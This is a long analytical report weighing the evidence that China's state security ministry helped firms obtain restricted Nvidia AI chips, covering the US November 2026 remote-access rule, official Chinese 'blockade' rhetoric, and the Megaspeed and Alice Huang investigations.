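C4ADS also examined purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, bought as part of larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials. That is about $30,000 a chip, close to the open-market price of an H100, so the buyers don't seem to have paid a large premium, although the price of a chip is hard to separate out when a contract covers other equipment. According to C4ADS,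 most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The defence links matter more than the government ties, because most Chinese universities are public and military use was Washington's main reason for the controls.

C4ADS does not mention the ministry in its summary of the findings. It also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, which it says may have links to China.

The data company Wirescreen has analysed the Chinese military's procurement records. The strength of such records as evidence that the military obtained a chip depends on the stage of the purchase. A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted a particular chip on a given date, and it may also state a budget and a purpose. It is not evidence that anybody delivered the chip, since no supplier may have bid, or the winner may have persuaded the buyer to accept a domestic processor. An award notice is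 stronger evidence because it normally identifies the seller and the price, and an acceptance record after delivery is stronger still.

Even a confirmed delivery does not show where the chip came from. An A100 that a Chinese laboratory bought in 2025 might have been smuggled in the month before, or imported legally in early 2022 and then resold inside China. A delivery to the army is also weak evidence about the ministry, which is a separate organization. A buyer that issued an open tender probably expected ordinary dealers to have the chips, since an open tender would be an odd way to order from a secret team.

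### Renting chips abroad

A company in Shenzhen can use H100s without importing them, which people in the trade call remote access. It can, for example, rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data there over the network, run the job and download the finished model.

Until November 2026, remote access to chips was generally outside the US export controls, which apply to goods, software and technical information moved from one place to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that rented H100s from a foreign data centre was therefore not smuggling, and neither was any official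 who helped it find one.

Under a 2023 rule, however, Chinese-owned companies needed a licence to buy the chips, even if the chips stayed abroad. Some in the industry wondered whether this requirement still applied after the Trump administration shelved a broader rule in 2025. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre under other ownership.

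Renting suits a commercial AI developer, but it suits a weapons laboratory or a security service much less, because the data and the finished model sit on machines that a foreign company controls and a foreign government could search. The supplier can also end the contract when the rules change. These customers have more reason than an internet company to want smuggled chips on their own premises, and they may be the ones an intelligence service would smuggle for.

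### The rule of November 2026

The bureau released a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, two days before the Times report. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Unusually, the bureau did not write it. The Treasury and the National Security Council did, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

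The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It does not ban renting computing power to these companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China. Officials will decide each application on its merits, with no presumption of refusal.

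"Significant" means more than 12 million on the bureau's scale for chip performance. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips, or fewer than 600 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A company could do a good deal of research with 760 H100s, but would need about four years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model on them. The limit covers both single sites and groups of data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

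The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large number to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Chip sellers and data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers. That will be hard when a customer hides its real owner, as a company set up for business cover would.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The bureau reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as other AI models, so someone will have to check that a company like ByteDance does not use capacity rented for recommendations to train other kinds of models.

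A separate part of the rule addresses ordinary smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The alleged smuggling route in the Florida case ran through Malaysia and Thailand. India is not on the list, although C4ADS found that some shipments passed through it.

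Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau also made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

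## What Chinese leaders said in public about breaking the technology blockade

China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the American rule on remote access before it took effect. On 17 November 2026 a spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures. On this view, a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is conducting normal trade.

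At home, Chinese officials and state media often use a harsher word, "blockade" (封锁). The officials who spoke to the Times called the team's assignment counter-blockade work, and Chen had used the same term in print seven months earlier.

### What "blockade" means in official language

Chinese leaders used the word "blockade" long before the chip controls. In August 1949, shortly before he proclaimed the People's Republic, Mao Zedong dared the United States to blockade China for eight or ten years, writing that by then the country would have solved all its problems. The party has told much the same story since, in which foreigners cut China off from something and China learns to make it.

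*Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, still uses the word in this sense. In *以长征精神砥砺科技强国初心* (2026), its editors mentioned "technology blockade" alongside "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. They wrote that China should respond by keeping control of its own development.

In *“最为悲壮的科技长征”，我们走到哪了* (2026), 长安街知事, a political news account linked to *Beijing Daily*, described a new etching process from the Chinese toolmaker Naura as an attempt to get round the "blockade" on lithography machines. Lithography prints a circuit's pattern on silicon, and etching cuts that pattern into the silicon. A factory that can't buy the best lithography machines struggles to print smaller memory cells, but it can stack the cells in layers, which depends more on etching deep, clean holes. Naura's process might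 help the Chinese memory maker CXMT produce such stacked chips without obtaining a banned machine.

### Chen's article in *Qiushi*

Chen's fullest public statement on the subject appeared in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, on 15 April 2026, China's annual National Security Education Day. The article is titled *提升护航高质量发展的国家安全能力*, and the newsletter Sinocism offers a machine translation, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026). Chen signed it as minister and secretary of the ministry's party committee.

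Party members generally treat articles in *Qiushi* as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). The propaganda department of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, for instance, reprinted the whole article in a study pack in May. Chen was therefore addressing a large audience of officials, most of whom do not work in intelligence.

Chen begins with the need to balance economic development and security. He then turns to foreign threats and lists six "struggles" that China must wage against them:

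- subversion, where Chen puts political security "in first place" and warns of foreign-backed uprisings;
- hegemony, which includes hitting back at tariff, trade and technology wars;
- separatism, above all in Taiwan;
- terrorism;
- espionage, which includes better Chinese export controls and safer supply chains;
- blockades.

Only political security gets an explicit rank. Blockades come last, perhaps only because they were added most recently. Chen puts retaliation for a foreign "technology war" under hegemony, so the struggle against blockades doesn't cover all of China's responses to American controls.

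Chen devotes one long sentence to the struggle against blockades. He begins with AI research, the AI industry and wider use of AI. He then calls for more original research and for work on "chokepoint" technologies, which a foreign supplier can cut off. He ends with protective measures, including judging the risks of new technologies, guarding the country's most important projects and preventing foreigners from stealing Chinese resources and core technology. The stated aim is technological self-reliance.

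Midway through, Chen says he wants to solve the problem of technologies that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging (要不来、买不来、讨不来). The phrase is Xi's. He used it in a speech to leading scientists in May 2018, a few weeks after Washington had cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, and concluded that China had to master core technologies itself. The study pack also quotes Xi saying in April 2016 that money could not buy core technology and that China had to develop its own. Most officials would recognise the phrase and draw the same conclusion, though someone who had just read about the team might take it as a hint that the ministry would get the technologies some other way.

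Chen does not mention chips, semiconductors or computing power in the article, but he does write about AI in war. He writes that technological competition between the great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat", and points to the use of AI to combine intelligence and identify targets in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) led with that passage rather than the one on blockades.

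Later in the article, Chen sets out eight programmes for the state security agencies. One is to equip them with advanced technology, led by AI. The ministry may therefore have a reason to want AI chips besides helping companies. An agency that uses AI models to search intercepted messages would want to run them on its own machines, for the same reasons that a weapons laboratory would be reluctant to rent chips abroad. Chen does not indicate where the hardware would come from, and domestic chips might be good enough for much of this work.

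### When the ministry took up the theme

Chen had already linked technology to national security in 2024, in an article for the tenth anniversary of Xi's "overall national security outlook", a doctrine that extends security from defence and policing to the economy, technology and other areas. To advance security, Chen called for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions, among other measures, according to a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in its introduction to *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. The theme was therefore public by about November 2024, the latest the campaign could have started.

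The separate struggle against blockades looks newer than the other five. In 2024 the ministry seems to have usually listed only those five. The addition would explain what was "expanded" about the mission that Faisal says Chen unveiled in April 2026.

Chen may have been publicly naming something his officers had done since 2024. He may also have been fitting the ministry's work to the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which he cites in his opening paragraph and which every ministry had to support.

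Chen addressed AI again in September 2026, in an article on governing the technology. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported the article on 13 September. Chen describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition and repeats Xi's policy of self-reliance, according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He also wants a system for preventing and controlling AI's security risks, which is closer to regulating the technology than to acquiring it.

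### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Central Science and Technology Commission is the top-level party body for Xi's self-reliance policy. The leadership set it up through a reorganisation plan published in March 2023. Under the plan, the commission reviews national science and technology strategies, chooses major research projects, directs the network of national laboratories, and coordinates civilian and military research. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles its administrative work.

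Commissions of this kind settle disputes between ministries. For example, the industry ministry might want scarce domestic AI chips for factories while the army wants them for weapons research. Neither could overrule the other, but a commission headed by a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, could decide. Ding Xuexiang, who heads this commission, is a Standing Committee member and a vice-premier.

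The commission's published tasks do not include buying foreign goods or gathering intelligence. But the party has not published the commission's budget, the minutes of its meetings or a full list of its members, so it is not known whether Chen or one of his deputies has a seat. A seat would make it easier for the commission to ask the ministry for help, though Chen could also take such a request directly from Xi.

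Ding's public appearances in the spring of 2026 fit the published tasks. On 30 April he chaired a meeting in Shanghai at which Xi called for more basic research. The speakers before Xi were the science and education ministers, the head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai's party secretary and several scientists, including the chief scientist of a superconductor company. Ding said that stronger original research would lead to self-reliance. The study pack that includes Chen's article also reprints the official report of the meeting.

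In May, Ding inspected energy and computing facilities in and around Beijing and said that computing power was an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to 陳, who cites the official news agency Xinhua. A leader with this view has a reason to want more chips from any source, but politicians in Washington and the Gulf make similar remarks when they open data centres.

### Xi on computing power

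On 16 October 2026, Xi called for careful planning and security in building a national computing network, and for turning computing power into economic growth, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026). He was speaking at a technology park in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind power and more than a hundred contracted data centre projects.

Xinhua's *读懂算力* (2026), published to go with the visit, reported that China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). An official plan sets a target of 9,800 by 2030. If the figures use the same 16-bit precision as the estimate for training Llama 3.1, the capacity in June equalled about 2.2 million H100s, and reaching the target would take the equivalent of another 7.6 million.

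Smuggling could supply only a small part of that. The servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme held at most about 14,000 chips. A full year at that rate would bring in some 170,000, about 2% of the gap. To meet the target, China needs domestic chips, licensed imports or both. Smuggled chips could still matter a great deal to a few developers. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips in one place, while a national total includes old and weak processors scattered over many sites.

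### The Long March comparison

Xi spoke in Beijing on 22 October 2026 to mark the 90th anniversary of the end of the Long March. In that retreat, from 1934 to 1936, the Red Army broke out of encirclement by Nationalist troops and crossed much of China on foot. State media, rather than Xi, used the occasion to compare the march with the pursuit of technological self-reliance.

In the full text of his speech on the 90th anniversary of the Long March victory, *在纪念中国工农红军长征胜利90周年大会上的讲话* (2026), Xi credits independence and realism with helping the Red Army break through one enemy blockade after another. Those blockades were military, and he draws the lesson that Marxism has to fit Chinese conditions. He mentions science and technology only in a list of ways to strengthen the army and does not connect them to the blockades. Xinhua's English report that day, *Xi calls for new achievements on new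 Long March* (2026), has no passage on technology.

*Science and Technology Daily* made the comparison explicit in an editorial, *走好新时代科技强国长征路* (2026), which appeared about two and a half hours before Xi began speaking. The editorial listed export controls, company blacklists and exclusion from technical standards as the obstacles on the new march. It repeated Xi's phrase about technologies that China can't ask for, buy or beg for, and concluded that China must make them itself. It also argued that China should stay open where it could rather than innovate in isolation. In *以长征精神淬炼科技报国之志* (2026), published the next day, a commentator at the paper applied the speech to scientists and urged them to turn the list of chokepoints into a record of self-reliance.

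Feng and Sun (2026) drew a similar connection in *Xi calls for new achievements on new Long March*, an article in the English-language state newspaper *Global Times*. They wrote that, according to Chinese experts, the march held lessons for scientific innovation.

Xi has invoked the Long March at moments of pressure before. In May 2019 he visited Yudu, where the march began, and told people to "pack our bags and set out again", according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping's new Long March* (2026). Washington had put Huawei on its trade blacklist only days earlier, and many observers took the remark as a reply. In October 2026 he may again have expected listeners to think of chips. But the comparison is about enduring hardship and self-reliance, so it does not fit well with buying Nvidia's processors through a broker.

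### Covert procurement and the other readings

Chen's sentence on blockades is best read as support for domestic technology. Its first half is about research and industry, and the phrase borrowed from Xi also supports this reading. But a security ministry doesn't design chips, so the sentence must describe a national effort to which the ministry contributes, and Chen's call for AI research doesn't describe his officers' duties. He treats the other struggles similarly. When discussing hegemony, he calls for dialogue between major powers, which is mainly diplomats' work.

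The second half, on preventing theft and protecting important projects, does describe the ministry's duties. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) lists counterintelligence, state security, and surveillance at home and abroad among the ministry's tasks. If Chen had a particular job in mind for his own officers, the one he named was catching foreigners who try to steal Chinese AI research. A company that had found a way to make better chips without the best foreign machines would be an obvious candidate for protection.

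All of this is compatible with covert procurement, but Chen never mentions it. His silence is weak evidence against it, since no intelligence minister would announce a smuggling operation in a party journal. The sentence is also weak evidence, because Chen would probably have written something like it if the team had never existed. *Science and Technology Daily*, which is not suspected of smuggling, used much of the same language. The decision to list blockades among the ministry's own struggles is somewhat better evidence, since it gives officers a political reason to look for ways to help. They could help by warning a chipmaker about a spy or by finding it a supplier.

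The shared term "counter-blockade" would be stronger evidence if the officials had taken it from an internal Chinese document or an intercepted conversation. They could also have read it in *Qiushi*, which is public, and used it to name activity they had learned about separately. The press accounts do not show where the officials got the term.

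## The Nvidia scandal of October and November 2026

Another story about Chinese intelligence and AI chips had been running for three weeks when the Times reported on the team. On 29 October 2026, the Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had grown close to a businesswoman named Alice Huang, and that US intelligence agencies had concluded she was passing information directly to Beijing. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought very large amounts of Nvidia hardware. She is not related to Jensen Huang.

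It is unclear how sure the agencies were. An Associated Press article, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), says both that they "determined" she was passing on information and that they suspect her of being a spy. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), says the US authorities have concluded she was an intelligence asset. An asset may not know whom they serve, so she could fit that description even if she had only talked about Nvidia to a business partner without knowing that he reported to the ministry. The agencies have not published their evidence, and neither article gives an example of anything she passed on.

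### Nvidia's inquiry and the resignation

On Sunday 8 November the Times reported that the two had had an affair. Nvidia announced the same day that it was investigating whether Jensen Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". It added that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The independent directors leading the inquiry were only starting work, so the statement was based on what the company knew that weekend.

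[CEO] resigned on 12 November. According to [news agency], the board had met the day before to consider removing him, after reports of a second affair, with an executive under him. Many boards would dismiss a chief executive for that alone, so the resignation adds little to the case that [Person B] was a spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "unsubstantiated" and a smear campaign.

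### What the FBI is investigating

President Trump told reporters on 9 November that the FBI was looking into the matter "in terms of something else" and that Jensen Huang would be "in good shape", according to *'FBI Looking Into It'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that Trump described an investigation of the romantic and business ties between the two Huangs. An unnamed source told NBC News that the criminal inquiry was about Megaspeed and that the Justice Department's National Security Division was leading it, with the FBI and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

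A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November supports NBC's source. It confirms a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which grew out of an inquiry into possible export violations. It does not mention spying, and it refers to Alice Huang only as the chief executive whom investigators interviewed. There may still be a separate espionage inquiry, since the FBI normally keeps counter-intelligence work secret and much of it never leads to charges.

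### Jensen Huang's return and testimony

On 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. Only days earlier the board's chair, Harvey Jones, had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump had called for the reinstatement the day before the announcement and cited the attorney general's assurance that nothing in the government's possession showed Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

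The board said it was confident, based on what senior US officials had told it, that his return posed no national security risk. Its own inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him continues. Neither Trump's statement nor the board's settles whether Alice Huang worked for the ministry, because a chief executive can be the target of an intelligence operation without having broken any law or making the company unsafe.

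On 1 December, members of the House of Representatives questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors. Press accounts of his opening statement differ slightly on how firmly he denied passing on secrets. According to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), he said he never gave Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information. According to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026), he said he did not believe he had.

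Even the firmer version leaves open whether she took information that he had not given her. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), at least once, in China, she had unmonitored access to devices of his that held sensitive Nvidia business information, including a smartphone and a PC. The committee does not allege that she copied anything, but an intelligence service would value even one chance at unmonitored access to the phone of Nvidia's chief executive. The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary, and its chairman, Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness" the same day, so the summary probably favours the most damaging parts of a long interview.

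Jensen Huang also told the committee that he had not known Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology. According to *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026), he said in his prepared remarks that the US government had never given him a "defensive briefing" about Alice Huang. The FBI offers these briefings to people it thinks a foreign intelligence service is targeting. Trump had reportedly heard about the suspicions by the autumn of 2025. If both accounts are right, the government went about a year without warning him. Investigators may have wanted to keep watching her, or thought the evidence too weak to act on.

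In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now accepted that there were reports of it and said he did not deny it, but maintained that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A week later, prosecutors alleged in the Shao indictment that it had.

### Megaspeed's purchases and customers

Press accounts generally describe Megaspeed as a 2023 spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese video game company. US officials have not published a founding date, but their November 2026 trade blacklist entry for Megaspeed fits this origin. It lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The legal entity may therefore be older than the name Megaspeed.

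According to *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Alice Huang began her career at Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm. The firm's founder, Kang Wei, bought and sold stakes in game companies, including 7Road, before moving into data centres and then into computing power abroad. The House committee calls Kang her "alleged husband". Jensen Huang told the committee that he does not know Kang.

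Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to reports by Bloomberg and the Times that C4ADS cites. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy between 74,000 and 123,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because some of the money will have been spent on networking equipment. Megaspeed was also an official Nvidia cloud partner, which brings priority access to chips. Nvidia's sales figures for Megaspeed are not public, and Jensen Huang told the committee that he could not recall them.

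Megaspeed rented computing power to customers in China, which was generally legal until the remote access rule of November 2026. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments for rented AI computing, linked to the Chinese internet group Alibaba. A rental business that large could explain most of Megaspeed's purchases without any chips entering China. It would also have put the company in contact with Chinese customers who wanted more Nvidia chips than they could legally import.

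After Reuters examined equipment records in a credit registry run by China's central bank, Tencent denied having had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed. The records show that companies tied to Alice Huang's family and associates had used AI servers and modules worth up to $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment, to raise finance. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms raised $301 million against AI equipment in China* (2026) puts the count at up to 764 servers and modules. Much of the equipment was in a Shanghai data centre built by Century Huatong, a game company in which Tencent owns about 10%.

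The records do not identify the chips as ones barred from China or explain how they got there, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). But one entry may describe Nvidia H100s. It lists 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a total computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 teraflops for 16-bit calculations, so 1,000 of them would provide 989 petaflops. Whoever filled in the form may have rounded 1,024 down to 1,000. The same number of H20s, the slower chip designed for China, would provide only about 150 petaflops.

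However, the H200 and H800 have the same rating as the H100, and Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence until autumn 2023. The entry is therefore good evidence that the servers held fast Nvidia chips, but weak evidence of smuggling.

### The inquiries in Washington and Singapore

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June American officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took the lead in the inquiry.

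Singapore's police and customs service had already begun investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that it first learned of Washington's interest on the day of the inspection, so the two governments had apparently been investigating the same company for months without sharing information.

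The Singapore police questioned Alice Huang that same day and impounded her passport because she did not live in the country. In February 2026 they concluded that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning and a ban on returning. She got her passport back on 26 February, after eight months, and left Singapore that day. *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Taiwan has also barred her.

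This outcome does little to clear or incriminate her. The police did not investigate her for espionage. They also lacked records they considered relevant, because Super Micro, which supplied servers, gave them little help, and repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little more. The inaccurate answers are also inconclusive, because both a spy and a chief executive worried about a fraud charge would have reason to play down her role.

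The American inquiry itself became controversial in November 2026, when the Times and Bloomberg reported that it had stalled after Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, compares these reports with the joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments and takes it to show that the work never stopped. The statement is less conclusive than that, because the departments promise to correct "inaccurate information" without identifying the reports they mean, and they give no dated step after June 2025. The House committee planned to interview Teter on 2 December.

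The *Financial Times* had also reported that the Commerce Department was slow to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the blacklist of companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department did so on 23 November, hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang. The department listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, six of which were part of the Megaspeed group. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

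Officials can list a company if they see a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny points out that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. The men charged in the Shao case face a more specific allegation, which prosecutors will have to prove in court.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had exported restricted chips to China, and on the day Jensen Huang resigned it promised to work "constructively and transparently" with the US government. It also says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025, two months after the inspection.

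### Li Ming

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors rely on fraud law when a buyer lies to a supplier about where servers are going. In February 2025 they charged several people in one such case, including Li Ming, a Chinese national now 52. Li allegedly told an American supplier that servers with Nvidia chips were for his own Singapore company. Prosecutors say the servers went to Malaysia and then to a third destination, which they have not identified. Li is on bail, and his lawyers declined to comment.

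On 21 November 2026, the same day as the Times report on the team, The Wall Street Journal reported that Li had been deeply involved in Megaspeed's activities and had taken part in major business decisions. According to The Hitavada's summary of the Journal report, he also played a role in other companies that traded Nvidia chips. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter. The charges do not name Megaspeed.

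If the Journal is right, one of the people running Megaspeed also allegedly lied to a supplier about where servers were going. That makes the suspicion of diversion at Megaspeed more plausible, though Li could have done different kinds of business through his own company and Megaspeed. Neither the charges nor the Journal's account, as relayed, connects Li with an intelligence service, and profit alone could explain fraud of this kind.

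### Chinese state money and the family's companies

On 20 November, the day before it reported on the team, the Times published findings on companies tied to Alice Huang's family. It drew on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, an American firm that traces foreign governments' commercial ties. The newspaper reported that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies linked to her family or business associates. The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. The Times also found extensive but mostly indirect links between these companies and state-owned contractors that supply the People's Liberation Army.

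The newspaper said the research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used computing power from the data centres. A link to a defence contractor can be remote. In the registry that Reuters examined, for example, a financing arm of AVIC, the state aviation and defence group, paid $57 million for 128 servers and leased them to Century Litong, a server-rental company in the same network. A finance company normally earns its return from the rent and has no use for the servers itself. Showing military use would require evidence such as a contract for computing time or records of the jobs the machines ran.

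The $3.6 billion is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese governments, especially local ones, fund data centres all over the country, and a big project might receive some of that money without its owners having any special connections. The total covers whole projects, including land, buildings and power supply, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. Strider's analysis is confidential, so outsiders can check only the part that rests on public filings.

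The *Financial Times* reported on the same business network at about the same time. According to *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026), one of the people the newspaper traced was an alleged figure in Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that Washington accuses of running online scams. A network that includes game-company investors and an alleged organised-crime figure may have arisen more from people seeking profit than from a plan made in Beijing. But intelligence services do use such people, and real businesses give them the best cover.

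### Whether the campaign came before the scandal

By the officials' estimate, the campaign began no later than November 2024, about 23 months before the scandal became public. The events behind the scandal began earlier, and which came first depends on how much longer than two years the campaign had been running. The table compares the latest possible start with a start in late 2022, when Chen took over the ministry.

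| Event | Date | If the campaign began in November 2024 | If the campaign began in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7Road spins off Megaspeed | 2023, by press accounts | Campaign came later | Campaign came first |
| Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware | 2022 to mid-2025 or later | Campaign began partway through | Campaign came before most of them |
| The two Huangs begin to communicate | Late 2023 | Campaign came later | Campaign came first |
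| Commerce Department opens its inquiry | 2024 | Campaign probably came later | Campaign came first |
| Singapore opens its inquiry | February 2025 | Campaign came first | Campaign came first |
| The Times reports the allegations | 29 October 2026 | Campaign came first | Campaign came first |

No published evidence shows which column is closer to the truth. The officials' words "at least" fit both, so the campaign may or may not be older than Megaspeed. If the campaign began as late as the autumn of 2024, Megaspeed was already at least a year old, and the ministry did not set it up as part of the campaign. The ministry could still have approached Megaspeed once it had the chips, the customers and a good relationship with Nvidia.

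The purchases are harder to date, because C4ADS gives a single total for four years. Megaspeed had bought enough by 2024 to attract the Commerce Department's attention, and Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025 should have ended direct sales. Most of the $4.6 billion in purchases may have come either before or after November 2024. A year-by-year breakdown would show which, and whether buying rose sharply at any point when the ministry might have started to help.

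The best evidence about the relationship is Jensen Huang's own testimony. He told the House committee that he and Alice Huang had been in "sporadic" communication from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. By this account, they first made contact roughly a year before the latest date the campaign could have started. They were probably still in touch well after Nvidia had stopped selling to her company and the Singapore police had taken her passport. He may have misremembered when the contact began, and he had reasons to make it sound slight, but an error of a few months would not change the order of events.

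The date they met also does not establish when the ministry became involved, if it ever did. Megaspeed was a large customer, so its chief executive had an ordinary commercial reason to cultivate Nvidia's. The ministry might have sent her to meet him, or it might have approached her later, after learning whom she knew. In the second case, the campaign could have begun after they met but before she started working for the ministry. US officials have not said publicly when they think that work began.

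No account shows what part, if any, Alice Huang played in the team's work. If she did work with the ministry, as US officials allege, another department or a provincial office could have handled her without the team's involvement. PTI connects the two stories only by timing, saying that the report on the team came "amid US scrutiny" of her.

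## How well each claim is supported

The accounts of the team in Faisal, Nagaland Post, 范 and Anadolu Ajansı all trace back to the unnamed officials who spoke to Buckley and Barnes. The allegation about Alice Huang has broader support, because a US senator has since discussed the intelligence on her under his own name.

In the table, "fair" means that people in a position to know have apparently said so, but little outside evidence supports them.

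| Claim | Kind of source | Independent support | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team exists | Unnamed officials | None in these four accounts | Fair |
| It reports to Chen | Unnamed officials, "multiple" of them according to Faisal | None in these four accounts | Fair |
| It helps firms acquire chips | Unnamed officials | Chen's published article puts blockades among the ministry's concerns but does not mention chips | Fair |
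| It helps firms smuggle chips | Unnamed officials | Guilty pleas show that brokers smuggle chips, but the charges 范 checked do not name the ministry | Weak |
| It gathers intelligence on the chip industry | Unnamed officials, and a named expert, Alex Joske, on the ministry's general habits | US hacking charges from 2018 and leaked university papers | Good for the ministry, fair for the team |
| The campaign is at least two years old | Unnamed officials | Chen's published call in 2024 for better ways to counter sanctions, which describes no operation | Fair |
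| The ministry worked with Alice Huang | Unnamed US officials, and a named senator on the intelligence and the FBI's interest | A reported foreign-agent inquiry, with no charge | Fair, but disputed |

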